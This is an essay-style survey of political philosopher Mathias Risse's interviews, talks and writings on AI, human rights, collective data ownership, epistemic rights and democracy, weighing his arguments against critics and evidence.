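# Mathias Risse's interviews and public talks on AI, rights and democracy

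## Who Risse is and where he has spoken about AI

Mathias Risse is a political philosopher at the Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard's school of public policy. He is a professor of human rights, global affairs and philosophy, and he directs the Carr-Ryan Center, formerly the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. His faculty profile, Harvard Kennedy School's *Mathias Risse*, also lists him as director of a program on the ethics of emerging technologies at Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics. According to the biography on his website, Risse grew up in a village in Westphalia, studied philosophy and mathematics at Bielefeld, and took a master's degree in mathematics in 1996 with a thesis in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. His Princeton doctorate (2000) dealt with collective rationality, roughly, what it takes for a group to decide reasonably. He taught at Yale and moved to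 Harvard in 2002. He chose to work outside a philosophy department. In The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions*, an interview of November 2025, he said political philosophers should theorize about justice, liberty and equality and then build bridges to social scientists, policymakers and the students who will put such ideas into practice. He sees it as his job to attend to "this whole arc from theory to practice".

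In his main work on technology, *Political Theory of the Digital Age* (2023), Risse argues that people increasingly live in "digital lifeworlds", surroundings shaped by digital technology, while their political practices have not kept pace. He therefore wants political philosophers to treat technology as part of their subject, and he reworks familiar ideas such as democracy to deal with AI, faked video and the mass collection of personal data.

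Since 2018 he has presented these ideas to people outside philosophy in podcasts, interviews, panels and a short magazine essay. One of these has a full transcript and several have only an announcement, so it matters which kind of record a quotation comes from.

### The records and how far to trust them

The fullest record is Carnegie Council's *AI & Human Rights* (2019), a podcast episode with a transcript. Alex Woodson of the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, interviewed Risse about an article he had written with Steven Livingston of George Washington University. The transcript keeps Risse's hedges and digressions along with his claims, but it contains some errors. In one sentence the "overwhelming fear of experts" expects general AI within two decades, where Risse presumably said "share". In another he denies that people encounter artificial intelligence "in any state",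 just after saying that they encounter a lot of it in specialized form; the transcript evidently omits the word "general". The first error is in a forecast, which is safer to paraphrase than to quote.

Edited interviews are good evidence of what Risse thinks but weaker evidence of how he argues for it. The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, cut its conversation with him "for length and clarity". In his answer on AI, he moves within a few lines from a new kind of intelligent being to the power of private companies to students who can no longer write anything long. He may have talked that way, or an editor may have taken out the steps in between. The newspaper also noted that, because of Harvard's speech regulations, he was not speaking as the center's director, so nothing in the interview counts as the center's position.

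The other edited conversation is an undated Q&A on Harvard Kennedy School's website. It must be from about 2018, since the school used it to introduce a conference for the Universal Declaration's seventieth anniversary. The school was interviewing its own professor about his own center's event, and nobody pressed him or asked a follow-up question about his largest claims, including that technology affects every right in the Declaration.

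Risse wrote a signed essay for a feature on AI by Goel, Saghafian and colleagues in the Kennedy School's magazine, where seven contributors each took a question. Elmendorf (2023), then the school's dean, introduced the essays in his letter for the Summer 2023 issue. One sentence in Risse's essay is garbled, even though a signed essay should be the safest source because the author chose the words. As printed, the sentence places the rise of "surveillance capitalism" in China. The term is Shoshana Zuboff's name for an economy in which companies profit by collecting data on people and predicting or shaping what they do. Risse plainly meant the democracies, since the sentence opens with the private sector in democratic countries and contrasts surveillance capitalism with the use of technology to improve democratic government. A stray comma could explain the error.

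FSU College of Law's *Mathias Risse Visits FSU to Discuss His New book* (2023) needs more care because it is the host's third-person summary of a talk at Florida State University, with only one direct quotation. The 2023 date is wrong. FSU College of Law's own list of book talks gives 18 March 2024, and its *In the News* dates the first event of the institute that hosted him to November 2023. The talk's reference to a year with many important elections also fits 2024. Risse told the audience that if you could choose a time to be alive, "roughly now is still a good choice", because the bad outcomes have not happened yet. The quotation looks sound, since he gave the Crimson nearly the same line some twenty months later. According to the summary, he also said of his own field that liberal philosophers have mostly left technology to Marxists, critical theorists and a branch of existentialism.

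*Mathias Risse*, from the Princeton podcast Policy Punchline in March 2021, sets out the questions the hosts asked him, including whether technology could be its own "ground of justice". In Risse's earlier work, a ground of justice is something people share that obliges them to justify to one another how certain goods are distributed. The hosts say that he discussed the question but do not give his answer.

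Convoco, a German foundation, has had Risse on its podcast at least twice, first for *How Human Rights Unify Our World* and then for *What is special about dignity?*, released on 21 March 2024. For the second episode, the foundation picked out a few first-person remarks. He doesn't mention AI in any of them, but one is relevant to it because he would like to keep the word "dignity" for humans, even though he sympathizes with breaking down barriers between humans and other forms of life.

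Event notices are the weakest evidence, because they show the topic and that the host expected Risse, but not what he said. University of Cambridge's *AI and Human Rights* (2024) listed him on a panel of four, and Fordham's *Can Democracy Survive AI?* (2024) listed him beside Mekela Panditharatne, who works on election integrity at the Brennan Center for Justice. Ripon College's *Professor Mathias Risse, Harvard University* advertised a talk on AI and democracy for 26 October without giving the year. The college was promoting a book published in February 2023, so the talk was most likely scheduled for October 2023. Its description of the talk matches the publisher's description of the book almost word for word.

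Risse also interviews others as a co-host of *Justice Matters*, the Carr-Ryan Center's podcast. In Justice Matters' *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2023) he interviewed Zuboff, and in Justice Matters' *An International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2026) he interviewed Yuval Shany, a fellow at Oxford's Ethics in AI Institute who has written a white paper on the subject. The center warns listeners in the feed for Carr-Ryan Center's *Justice Matters* (2026) that guests' views are their own. Inviting Shany shows that Risse finds the subject worth discussing, but not that he supports Shany's bill of rights. The same caution applies to "Towards Life 3.0", a series of talks that Risse organized and named after a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, and which includes Risse and Zuboff (2021). There is better evidence that he agrees with Zuboff, because he adopts her term in his signed essay. Carr-Ryan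 Center's *Justice Matters* also lists an episode on the ethics of AI with the former OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig, but it doesn't name the interviewer, so there is too little evidence to count the episode among Risse's appearances.

| Date | Outlet or host | Format | Subject | What the record offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Harvard Kennedy School | Q&A | Technology and the Universal Declaration at 70 | His answers, in an institutional interview |
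| 7 August 2019 | Carnegie Council | Podcast | AI and human rights, near and far future | Full transcript |
| March 2021 | Policy Punchline | Podcast | Global justice and technology | Hosts' summary |
| 22 March 2021 | Risse and Zuboff | Talk in a series he organized | Surveillance capitalism and democracy | Video; Zuboff is the speaker |
| Summer 2023 | Goel and colleagues, in the Kennedy School's magazine | Signed essay | AI and human rights | His own text |
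| 26 October, probably 2023 | Ripon College | Public talk | AI and democracy | Notice only |
| 15 December 2023 | Justice Matters | Podcast, as host | Surveillance capitalism | Zuboff's views |
| 18 March 2024 | FSU College of Law | Online book talk | The 2023 book | Host's summary, one quotation |
| 21 March 2024 | Convoco | Podcast | Human dignity | Remarks the host selected |
| 7 May 2024 | University of Cambridge | Panel | AI and human rights | Notice only |
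| 17 October 2024 | Fordham | Panel | AI and democracy | Notice only |
| November 2025 | The Harvard Crimson | Edited interview | His work in general, with one answer on AI | His answers, shortened |
| 2 March 2026 | Justice Matters | Podcast, as host | An international AI bill of human rights | Shany's views |

### The Universal Declaration

Risse approaches AI from human rights, starting with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the 1948 United Nations document whose 30 articles list the rights of every human being. They range from protection against discrimination and fair judicial procedure to free speech and political participation. He told Carnegie Council that the document was new in its reach. Societies had long treated many kinds of abuse as normal and ranked people so that some hardly mattered. The Declaration rejected all of that at once and gave every human being a claim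 to certain protections and provisions. In the 2018 Q&A with Harvard Kennedy School, he described its purpose in more political terms, saying that everyone should be able to live a decent life, benefit from power and be protected from its excesses.

Risse argued in 2019 that people in each era have to ask again what a given right on the list is about, because technology and politics change the dangers to it. Free speech is his easiest example. The right has not changed since 1948, but much public speech now passes through internet platforms, and the companies that run them decide what stays up. Anyone who wants to protect free speech therefore now needs a view on content moderation.

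This way of reading explains how the Declaration, which is older than the internet, can apply to AI. But if a right must be reinterpreted in every era, the text alone cannot settle how to respond to a new danger, so Risse has to supply the argument himself each time. Two people who both accept the Declaration may still disagree completely about, for example, whether a company may sell predictions about its customers.

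The Declaration's restriction to humans also concerns him. In 2019 he pointed out that it already left the protection of animals an open question. In 2018 he suggested that intelligent machines might one day refuse to accept being excluded, and that people might then have to rethink the document's scope and even its name.

### What he means by AI

Asked to define artificial intelligence in 2019, Risse told Carnegie Council that the idea belongs together with machine learning and big data. He described intelligence, in an everyday sense, as the ability to make predictions about the future and solve complex tasks, and artificial intelligence as that ability in a machine. Machine learning, he said, is the mathematics behind it, mainly algorithms that keep getting better at "teasing out patterns and regularities from data". Big data is the enormous amount of information that people generate whenever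 they use a networked device, and that companies and governments accumulate.

He argued that these depend on one another in a definite order. Without the mass of data, the algorithms would have no regularities to find, and without those regularities, he said, artificial intelligence of any kind would be a nonstarter. Parole, which he had mentioned in the 2018 Q&A as a decision that courts now base partly on algorithms, illustrates this. Officials hold records on many thousands of former prisoners. A learning algorithm searches those records for traits associated with reoffending. The resulting program then uses a new prisoner's details to predict whether that prisoner will reoffend, and a parole board reads the prediction.

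This is too strong as an account of AI in general. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess from only the rules and games against itself. Neither program needed large amounts of data about people's lives. Risse's order of dependence does hold for the systems he was talking about, the ones that score, sort and watch people and that worried human rights groups in 2019. His account also leaves out computing power. Training a modern AI system takes vast numbers of specialized chips as well as data, so someone who owns data but has no access to chips cannot do much with it. Risse's political argument is about data because he treats data as the foundation of AI, and someone who started from chips would ask about different owners.

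He also distinguished "artificial specific intelligence", which most writers call narrow AI, from artificial general intelligence. Specific intelligence is very good at one kind of task, and his examples were smartphones, self-driving vehicles and robots. Artificial general intelligence would handle a very wide range of tasks, as humans do. He said that no such machine existed in 2019 but that one was possible in the future.

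The distinction between specific and general AI was easy to apply at the time, but has become much harder to apply since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A single language model can now draft a contract, find the fault in a computer program and tutor a student in chemistry, so it isn't "specific", and no one built it for any of those tasks in particular. Current models meet, or come close to meeting, the first half of his 2019 description, a machine that takes on "a very large range of issues and topics". The second half, that such a machine would "basically mimic human intelligence", is vaguer, and he offered no test for when the mimicry is good enough. Two people could therefore accept his definition and still disagree about whether artificial general intelligence already exists.

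## Why he thinks control of data decides the future of democracy

In his 2023 essay for HKS Magazine, Risse compared control over data to control over land, which shaped preindustrial societies, and control over machines, which shaped the industrial age. He expects control over data to shape the future in much the same way. The abstract of his 2019 talk for Harvard's CRCS, *Data as Collectively Generated Pattern*, opens more bluntly: "Data ownership is genuine power."

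Land gave its owners power because other people needed it to live, and a peasant without any had to accept the landlord's terms. But nobody needs someone else's browsing records to survive, and anyone who obtains those records can copy them without depriving the first holder of them. Risse accepts this in his book, where he notes that data, unlike oil, are not scarce. Controlling data must therefore give power for a different reason.

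His argument in the essay has three steps. Collecting and mining data makes a society "legible", meaning that whoever holds the data can see what people do, where and with whom. They can then predict both large trends and what a particular person will do. Those who control the data and the algorithms can use these predictions to shape behavior. Suppose an online shop learns that customers who look at a product three times in a week usually buy it unless shipping costs more than five dollars. The shop can forecast its sales, but it can also waive the shipping fee for the customers who are hesitating. A political campaign could similarly target supporters who stay home when they think their side is sure to win.

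The last step is the weakest. The shop changed what its customers did because it had the forecast and also set the price. A university laboratory with the same records could predict the purchases equally well but not influence them. Data give power over behavior mainly to those who also run the app, the news feed or the store. Large platforms have the data and run the feed, so all of their power is easily attributed to the data. A law that took away their data and left them the feed would probably weaken them less than Risse's comparison suggests. Risse left computing power out of his 2019 account of AI but includes it in the preface to his book. He expects the cost of supercomputers to leave the most advanced AI mostly to rich private companies, except where wealthy governments fund their own programs.

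People outside philosophy have reached similar views about data. Harvard Magazine's *At Harvard, AI Meets "Post-Neoliberalism"* reports that the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu argued on a panel that those who control data increasingly shape social outcomes, including through political manipulation. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, sketches a hopeful scenario alongside a grim one. In the hopeful one, AI agents could shift power toward citizens by checking a politician's claims against the evidence and the politician's past statements with little effort, which now takes time and expertise. That would make the public harder to manipulate, although a citizen who relies on a company's agent also shows the company which claims the citizen doubts.

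Risse leaves room for Page's hopeful scenario. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy* (2021), Risse wrote that AI and democracy are not "natural allies" and that AI will serve democratic purposes only with deliberate design and much political will. This partly answers Kehlenbach, who accused him of technological determinism in a 2024 review of his book. Kehlenbach mainly objected to what Risse writes about general AI, but the same complaint could be made about the sequence of land, machines and data. On data, at least, Risse thinks politics can still decide who holds the power.

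### China and the democracies

In the 2023 essay, Risse recalled that ten or fifteen years earlier, many observers had expected China's growing wealth and middle class to bring democracy and then better protection of human rights. Instead, the Communist Party upgraded its system of rule with mass data collection and AI. Companies in democratic countries also collected and mined data, but governments there made no comparable effort to use the technology to improve democracy.

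Risse had made the point two years earlier, without the magazine's garbled wording, in *The Fourth Generation of Human Rights* (2021), where he wrote that it was the countries committed to democracy and human rights that "ended up with surveillance capitalism". He thinks these countries must now adapt democracy and human rights to the new technology if both are to survive, partly by strengthening what he calls epistemic rights, which protect people as knowers and as people about whom things are known.

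Both halves of the contrast need qualification. In 2019 Risse told Carnegie Council that China was developing a "massive scale social scoring system", but by the early 2020s China had built a patchwork of court blacklists for people who had not paid their debts, ratings of companies and local trials, with no single score for every citizen. The police's use of cameras and phone data in Xinjiang is better evidence for his point. Among the democracies, the European Union has passed a series of laws on privacy, online platforms and AI, and Risse acknowledged in 2019 that some European countries were doing better than the United States. But those laws mostly restrain companies, which doesn't achieve his other aim of having governments use technology to govern more democratically.

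He discussed the companies again on 20 September 2024, when he opened a forum at the Kennedy School. The event launched "Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?", a program he was to direct with Zuboff. The center based it on her work and his 2023 book, according to Church and Feng in *Harvard Kennedy School's Carr Center Holds Inaugural Event for 'Surveillance Capitalism' Initiative*. In the remarks quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Ending Surveillance Capitalism*, he began with phones, which people think of as extensions of their own powers and which he touches first thing in the morning and last thing at night. Companies process the data from these devices commercially, he said, so people's future living arrangements depend on firms that are in business "to make profits" and have no vision of the common good to advance. He gave this as one reason the subject is now a human rights issue.

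Risse's contrast doesn't explain why the democracies took this path, but Zuboff offered an explanation for the United States. In the 1990s, she said, the Clinton administration wanted the private sector to lead the development of the internet, while others in Washington were trying to draft a comprehensive privacy law. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, intelligence agencies wanted information that the Constitution barred them from collecting on civilians themselves. They could get it from the young internet companies, so the government left those companies alone. If she is right, surveillance capitalism grew partly because a democratic state found it useful, and the difference from China is smaller than Risse's contrast implies.

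The speakers at the forum disagreed about the remedy. Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition chief, insisted that it was not too late to stop the exploitation of personal data. The journalist Maria Ressa thought it was almost too late. Zuboff argued that the time for effective regulation had passed. In her view, regulation always means the government asking a company to do a little more of one thing and a little less of another, and nobody should bargain like that over something catastrophic for society.

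### Who should own the patterns

Vestager summed up Europe's privacy law at the forum with the words "You own your data." Risse had argued against that idea five years earlier. He told Carnegie Council that the debate ran between two extremes. On one view, all the data that people generate belong to them as individuals. On the other, data belong to the companies whose devices and platforms made it possible to generate them. He rejected both, with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

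1. Data are useful to companies and governments because they reveal regularities, which make it possible to predict what one person will do from the records of many similar people.
2. Those many people produce the regularities together.
3. The regularities therefore belong to the whole group that generates them, and the group should own them democratically.

His book makes the first premise more exact. Risse defines a "collectively generated pattern" as a statement that, under the social conditions of a certain country, people with features F will, with probability p, do action A in circumstances C. He calls such patterns "social facts", a term from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who found that suicide rates differed between religious communities. He sets apart personal data that reveal something important about someone. His argument is about records that matter only in bulk, so it doesn't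 place anyone's medical file under democratic control.

Location data from cars can illustrate the argument. Risse mentioned GPS as a source of data, but this example is not his. Suppose a driver's phone shows that the car stood still near a bridge at 8:10 on a rainy Tuesday. This doesn't help predict traffic, because the driver may have stopped to pick up a friend. But ten thousand such traces, collected over a year, show that traffic on the bridge slows down at eight o'clock on nearly every rainy weekday. A company can use this pattern to forecast the next day's traffic jam and sell the forecast, even to a driver who has never shared any data. If one driver withdraws their data, the forecast hardly changes.

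The example supports the first two premises and shows what is wrong with individual ownership. Each driver would own a trace worth almost nothing and couldn't stop the forecast by withholding it. The step to the third premise is much harder to justify, because people produce many things together that nobody thinks they own. The speakers of a language jointly produce its grammar, but a linguist who works out the rules and sells a textbook doesn't owe them a share of the proceeds. Joint production alone doesn't establish ownership, so Risse needs a further moral premise.

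*Data as Social Facts* (Risse, 2023) defends collective ownership in a moral rather than a legal sense. Risse draws on Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist who argued that nobody could own the high seas. Grotius's reasons were that one ship's passage doesn't hinder another's, that everyone gains from trade if the seas stay open, and that nobody can occupy water as a farmer occupies a field. Risse thinks these reasons no longer work well for the seas, where overfishing is now a problem, but do work for ideas, because everybody else can still grasp an idea after one person has. He extends this argument to patterns in data.

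This is a good argument against letting one company monopolize a pattern, but a weaker one for democratic ownership, because Grotius wanted the seas open to anyone who could reach them and did not want a public body to decide who could sail. Katz (2018), in *Data governance in a digital age*, drew on the same argument and recalled Grotius's comparison with a man who forbids others to light a torch from his own. By that reasoning, an advertising company may use the traffic pattern as freely as the drivers. Risse seems to need more than Grotius's argument to justify excluding the company, or even setting conditions on its use of the pattern.

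The companies also have a claim, because nobody would have recorded the traces or found the pattern without their devices and algorithms. Risse replies in the book that the algorithms find something only because the records reflect an underlying social reality. That is true, but the drivers and the company were both necessary, so the reply doesn't settle how much each should get. Risse would allow companies compensation for their work and incentives to do it, but no further profit. He contrasts this with John Locke's theory that people come to own land by working on it, which later writers applied to ideas to justify far more generous rights. The effect of his proposal depends on the size of the payment. If it takes very high profits to persuade anyone to build a mapping service, the company might end up with nearly as much as an owner would.

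It is also unclear who the group is. The "ensemble of people who generate them", as Risse put it in the interview, might be ten thousand drivers, the city's residents or an app's users in forty countries. Only some of these groups have a way to vote. *Data commons* (van Maanen, Ducuing and Fia, 2024) describes one arrangement that might fit, in which a community collectively and sustainably governs its data. A drivers' association could give its forecasts to the city's traffic office and refuse them to advertisers. Such an arrangement is harder to imagine for a pattern drawn from a billion people. In *Data as Collectively Generated Patterns*, Risse (2021) concluded that the internet should presumably be designed very differently, and granted that the idea needed more work.

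In the 2023 magazine essay, Risse writes that social justice requires "democratic control" of data collection and data mining, and that regulation should ensure that what data reveal is used for the general benefit. He doesn't mention ownership, which makes his position easier to defend. He no longer has to show that people own what they jointly produce, only that the patterns in the data affect them all. A government can likewise regulate a bank or a power company without owning it, on the grounds that such firms have power over everyone, whoever built them. Salomé Viljoen makes a similar argument in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), where she writes that data relate people to one another and so create interests that individual rights cannot represent, which calls for democratic ways of governing how data are produced.

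Control also gives citizens less than ownership would. Regulating a company lets them tell it what not to do, but only ownership would let them demand a share of its income. Risse's book of the same year still argues for collective ownership, so he was probably simplifying for magazine readers rather than changing his mind. Both versions carry the risk that "democratic" control in practice means control by whoever runs the government.

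### People shut out of work

In 2018, Risse described another threat to democracy. He told Harvard Kennedy School that large parts of the population might be excluded from work because they lacked the training, and that they would then also be "increasingly irrelevant as participants in our political processes". He also said that new technology had almost always created more and better jobs than it destroyed, and might do so again. Machines could take over parts of demanding jobs and leave people more time for friends and education.

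The evidence on the first half of this warning is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, the Banque de France found in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. Young people may be finding it harder to get started in some occupations, but that is well short of large parts of the population being excluded.

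The people affected may also differ from the ones Risse was worried about, those without enough education. In the same 2023 magazine feature as Risse's essay, the economist Lawrence Summers predicted that AI would threaten "the cognitive class" and would replace doctors in diagnosing patients before it replaced nurses in helping them out of bed.

Neither labor study measured whether people without work vote less or lose influence over policy, so neither tests the political half of Risse's warning. He didn't explain the connection between work and political influence in the interview. Retired people are a difficulty for his view because they don't work and politicians still court them, though they also have pensions, free time and organizations that speak for them. A more plausible version of his warning would be about bargaining power. Workers can strike, and governments depend on taxes on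 their wages. If machines did most of the work, people might keep the vote but lose these other ways of influencing the government.

### The United States in 2025

By 2025 Risse was most worried about his own country. On 16 October he moderated a panel with Zuboff, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the data scientist Cathy O'Neil (Harvard Kennedy School, *Surveillance Capitalism, Power, and our Democratic Future*, 2025). Yoder reported for the center that he opened it by describing a "dramatic sea change" in American policy. The government's new AI Action Plan had replaced talk of safety and ethics with talk of opportunity. He called this "a different kind of regulation of the private sector" and warned against mistaking it for deregulation. As he read it, the plan dropped human rights, brought the government and the big technology firms closer together, invested heavily in data infrastructure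 powered by fossil fuels, and promoted American AI abroad to countries that it treated as competitors or customers, never as partners.

In 2021 and 2023, Risse contrasted a Chinese state that used data to rule with democracies that left data to companies. He was now describing a democracy whose government was drawing closer to those companies, which doesn't fit that contrast very well.

Zuboff went further than Risse. She told the audience that the share of the world's people living in democracies fell from 51 percent in 2004 to 28 percent in 2024, as surveillance capitalism grew, and she called the connection "causality". Two trends occurring together don't show that one caused the other. The figures also depend heavily on India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates political systems, stopped counting India as a democracy during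 those years, which could account for most of the fall.

She wanted to abolish the basic mechanisms of surveillance capitalism, starting with the secret extraction of data on a massive scale. Under Risse's proposal, by contrast, somebody would still have to collect the data so that the public could own or control the patterns in it. The two agree that companies shouldn't treat the data as their property. Nelson wanted new public institutions, including regional "public AI labs" and a national registry of high-risk systems. O'Neil wanted routine audits of algorithms, but added that an algorithm can treat every group fairly and still damage democracy, a problem that an audit for discrimination wouldn't help with.

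Risse told The Harvard Crimson that November that human rights were at risk in many places, but that the most significant fight for their future and for democracy's was in the United States. He said Americans were questioning their commitment to democracy and human rights as never before, and he saw a push toward authoritarian government and a Christian nationalist movement gathered around a strong leader. Data had little to do with his reasons. He also saw states, cities, some universities and street protesters pushing back, and he told the interviewer that the outcome was not inevitable.

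## Which rights AI affects and who should protect them

In 2018 Risse told Harvard Kennedy School that technology was affecting "the realizability of every single right" in the Universal Declaration, presumably meaning whether people can actually enjoy the rights they formally have. He included good effects, and in the same conversation hoped that constant health monitoring would detect illness before symptoms appeared and that technology would help reduce poverty. In this broad sense, the claim is probably true. Even the right to a nationality now depends partly on whether a government's database lists someone as a citizen. But a human rights organization can't use a claim about every right to decide where to start, and Risse's comments on particular rights are more useful.

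### Discrimination, fair procedure and free speech

Much discrimination now happens through the way people collect and analyze data, Risse told Carnegie Council in 2019. He was concerned that data from a racist past would lead to similarly racist decisions in the future. Suppose that in each of two neighborhoods, 40 of every 100 former prisoners commit another offense. The police patrol one neighborhood heavily and arrest 30 of the 40, but arrest only 15 in the other. A program trained on the arrest records will rate people from the heavily patrolled neighborhood as twice as dangerous, and a parole board that relies on its ratings will keep more of them in prison. This can happen without anyone intending it, and if race and address are correlated, it can happen along racial lines even when the program has no data on race.

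Even perfect records wouldn't settle what protection against discrimination requires. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. A program labels 50 people in group A as high-risk, 40 of them correctly, and 20 people in group B, 16 of them correctly. In each group, it finds 80 percent of the reoffenders, and 80 percent of the people it labels reoffend. But it wrongly labels 10 of the 50 people in group A who don't reoffend, or 20 percent, and only 4 of the 80 in group B, or 5 percent. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that a program that raises any false alarms cannot make all three rates equal when the groups reoffend at different rates, so someone has to decide which inequality matters most. Risse asked what discrimination looks like today but didn't choose a measure, and nothing in the Declaration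 favors one.

In 2018, Risse gave parole as an example of a decision based on algorithms. Parole is also a matter of fair procedure, because a prisoner can dispute a board member's reasons but would find it much harder to dispute a formula that a company keeps secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a similar complaint from a man whose judge, before sentencing him, had seen a risk score calculated with a secret formula. The court let the sentence stand but required that judges who receive such scores also receive written warnings about the scores' limits.

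On free speech, Risse mentioned content moderation, deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio made with AI) and bots (automated accounts that often pose as people). In 2019 he accused governments that manipulate people online of creating "artificial stupidity rather than artificial intelligence". Deepfakes and bots mainly harm listeners and don't stop anyone from speaking, so a right that protects speakers from censors does little to help. If a thousand bots join a discussion, everyone can still post, but readers can no longer tell how many people hold an opinion. Once convincing fakes are common, a politician can also dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

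### Epistemic rights

Risse proposes epistemic rights to address harms like these. His 2023 essay for HKS Magazine explains what these rights give people "as both knowers and knowns". As knowers, people are entitled to share in the wealth of information that modern societies generate. As knowns, they are entitled to reasonable control over their personal data and a voice in how others use the accumulated data to change society.

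Risse's definition covers more than privacy. If a city removes the names from its bus-card records and uses the records to decide which routes to close, nobody learns where any passenger went, so the passengers keep their privacy. Under his definition, they could still demand to see the ridership figures and to have a say in how the city uses them.

Risse has given different answers about whether these rights are new. In *Brave New World*, a January 2023 post on his publisher's blog, he wrote that "new kinds of rights will be needed" and that a new generation of epistemic rights must join the canon (Risse, 2023). In the later magazine essay, he wrote that the Declaration had contained some of these rights since 1948, when there were far fewer ways of knowing and being known, and that they should now become more central.

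The two answers are compatible if we consider the parts of his definition separately. Article 12 of the Declaration already protects privacy, Article 19 includes the freedom to seek and receive information, and Article 27 gives everyone a share in the benefits of science. A say in how others use pooled data is harder to find in the Declaration. Article 21 gives people a right to take part in their country's government, but private companies hold much of the data, and the public doesn't elect their managers. The new right is therefore mainly political. It would also be hard to enforce, because a court can more easily check whether a company deleted a file than whether the public had enough say.

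He also wrote in the magazine that protecting epistemic rights now would help to preserve a distinctively human life if AI took over, which he said many experts thought plausible well within this century. He didn't explain how the rights would help. An AI that had seized power would have no need to respect human rights law, so they could help only by changing how people build and restrict such systems beforehand.

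In a review of Risse's 2023 book, Kehlenbach praised its account of how technology disrupts knowing and being known as its most important contribution, and listed some of the rights that follow from it, such as rights to education about data and to a part in designing technical systems. But Kehlenbach doubted that Risse could rely so heavily on public reason, John Rawls's idea that citizens should justify political decisions to one another with reasons that people of different faiths and worldviews can accept. Kehlenbach asked how public reason could survive a technology that changes how people understand life itself.

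That objection was about general AI, but a version of it applies to deepfakes and bots. If people stop trusting shared evidence, they will also find it harder to agree on the rights that would restore their trust. Risse's statements allow a partial reply. People already have the Declaration and can strengthen the epistemic rights in it, so they don't have to agree on everything from scratch. They would have to do so while they can still reason together, which fits his repeated advice not to wait.

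In the book, Risse compares a pornographic deepfake that its maker never shares to a fantasy in someone's mind, and concludes that the law should target distribution. Collins (2024) objected that this leaves it unclear when a video counts as a fantasy and when it counts as property. His conclusion also fits badly with his definition of epistemic rights. If people are entitled to reasonable control over their personal data, a woman whose photographs a stranger has turned into pornography seems to have a complaint before he sends the file to anyone. Risse could answer that "reasonable" control doesn't extend to what others do in private. Legislators have disagreed about this too. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish such images, while a British law of the same year also made it a crime to create them.

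### Weak and strong governments

In *Brave New World*, Risse wrote that a good digital future needs structural changes as well as rights, and that these changes would require governments able to carry them out. In 2019 he told Carnegie Council that the big technology companies were "a couple of generations ahead" of what governments could do or even understand. He thought the problem was especially bad in the United States, where the first Trump administration was "singularly uninterested" in regulation. But he wasn't sure he wanted governments to catch up. He said that when a government such as China's or Russia's develops the technology to rule its people, "the possibilities are endless", and that this is scary from a human rights standpoint.

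A government has to understand AI to protect people from the companies, but that understanding also lets it use AI against its own citizens.

Democratic control of data, which Risse called for in 2023, is a partial solution because voters can remove a government that spies on them. But they may not know about the spying, and a majority may not mind if the police watch only a minority. Elected governments also have reasons to want the technology. Yuval Shany, the international lawyer whom Risse later interviewed, said in August 2025 on the Oxford podcast *Accelerating AI Ethics* that states see AI as a source of power, especially for their security services and armed forces. He expected them to resist rules that would take that power away.

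The dilemma is less severe than it first appears, because a government doesn't need the same powers to check a technology as to use it. Drug regulators can reject a medicine without owning a factory. Similarly, a legislature could let one agency inspect the companies' systems and forbid it to pass personal data to the police. Some expertise would still carry over, since an inspector who knows why a face-recognition system fails could also help the police build a better one. Risse has said publicly what regulation should achieve, but not which body should regulate or with what powers.

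### Human rights organizations

He has said more about people outside government. In Convoco's podcast on how human rights unify the world, from around the Declaration's seventy-fifth anniversary in December 2023, he described human rights activists as "a structure completely separate from states" whose job is to make sure that states help individuals flourish instead of grabbing power or accumulating money. He argued that these networks matter much more now that states are so divided. He also thought the movement was prepared for the new problems that technology brings, including the question of which new rights people need.

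His center was already working on such problems in 2019. One of its fellows, Mark Latonero, studied humanitarian relief, where refugees often have to hand over data in exchange for help. Risse said that a mix-up in the records can cause serious problems later, and that agencies gain power over refugees from knowing so much about them. Two other fellows, Teresa Hodge and her daughter Laurin Leonard, were developing an algorithm to help people released from prison find work. Employers usually see only a criminal record and an often poor credit score, and the algorithm would give them more informative data.

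Refugees in Latonero's work have to reveal too much, while the former prisoners suffer because employers know too little about them. Risse clearly doesn't want data kept to a minimum. The issue in both cases is how much control people have over what others know about them. The jobs project could reduce that control if it succeeded, because once most applicants supplied the extra data, an employer might assume that anyone who didn't had something to hide.

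Organizations like these can expose abuses, bring lawsuits and build useful tools, but they can't force a company to open its systems to them. They also depend on governments that can still be embarrassed. When states are divided, they put less pressure on one another, which leaves activists with more to do but also gives governments less to fear from exposure. Activists are therefore most effective where courts and a free press already work, and least effective in the countries whose use of AI frightened Risse in 2019.

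### Shany's AI bill of human rights

Shany wants to give such organizations clearer law to use. He sat on the United Nations Human Rights Committee from 2013 to 2020 and chaired it for a year, according to Harvard Kennedy School. Shany (2025) argues in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* that existing rules on AI are mostly too general or too technical. On the Oxford podcast he compared the principles in the Council of Europe's convention on AI, such as equality and dignity, to "motherhood and apple pie", because everyone agrees with them but applying them is difficult. The European Union's AI Act prescribes detailed checks, including a review of fundamental rights, but doesn't define those rights.

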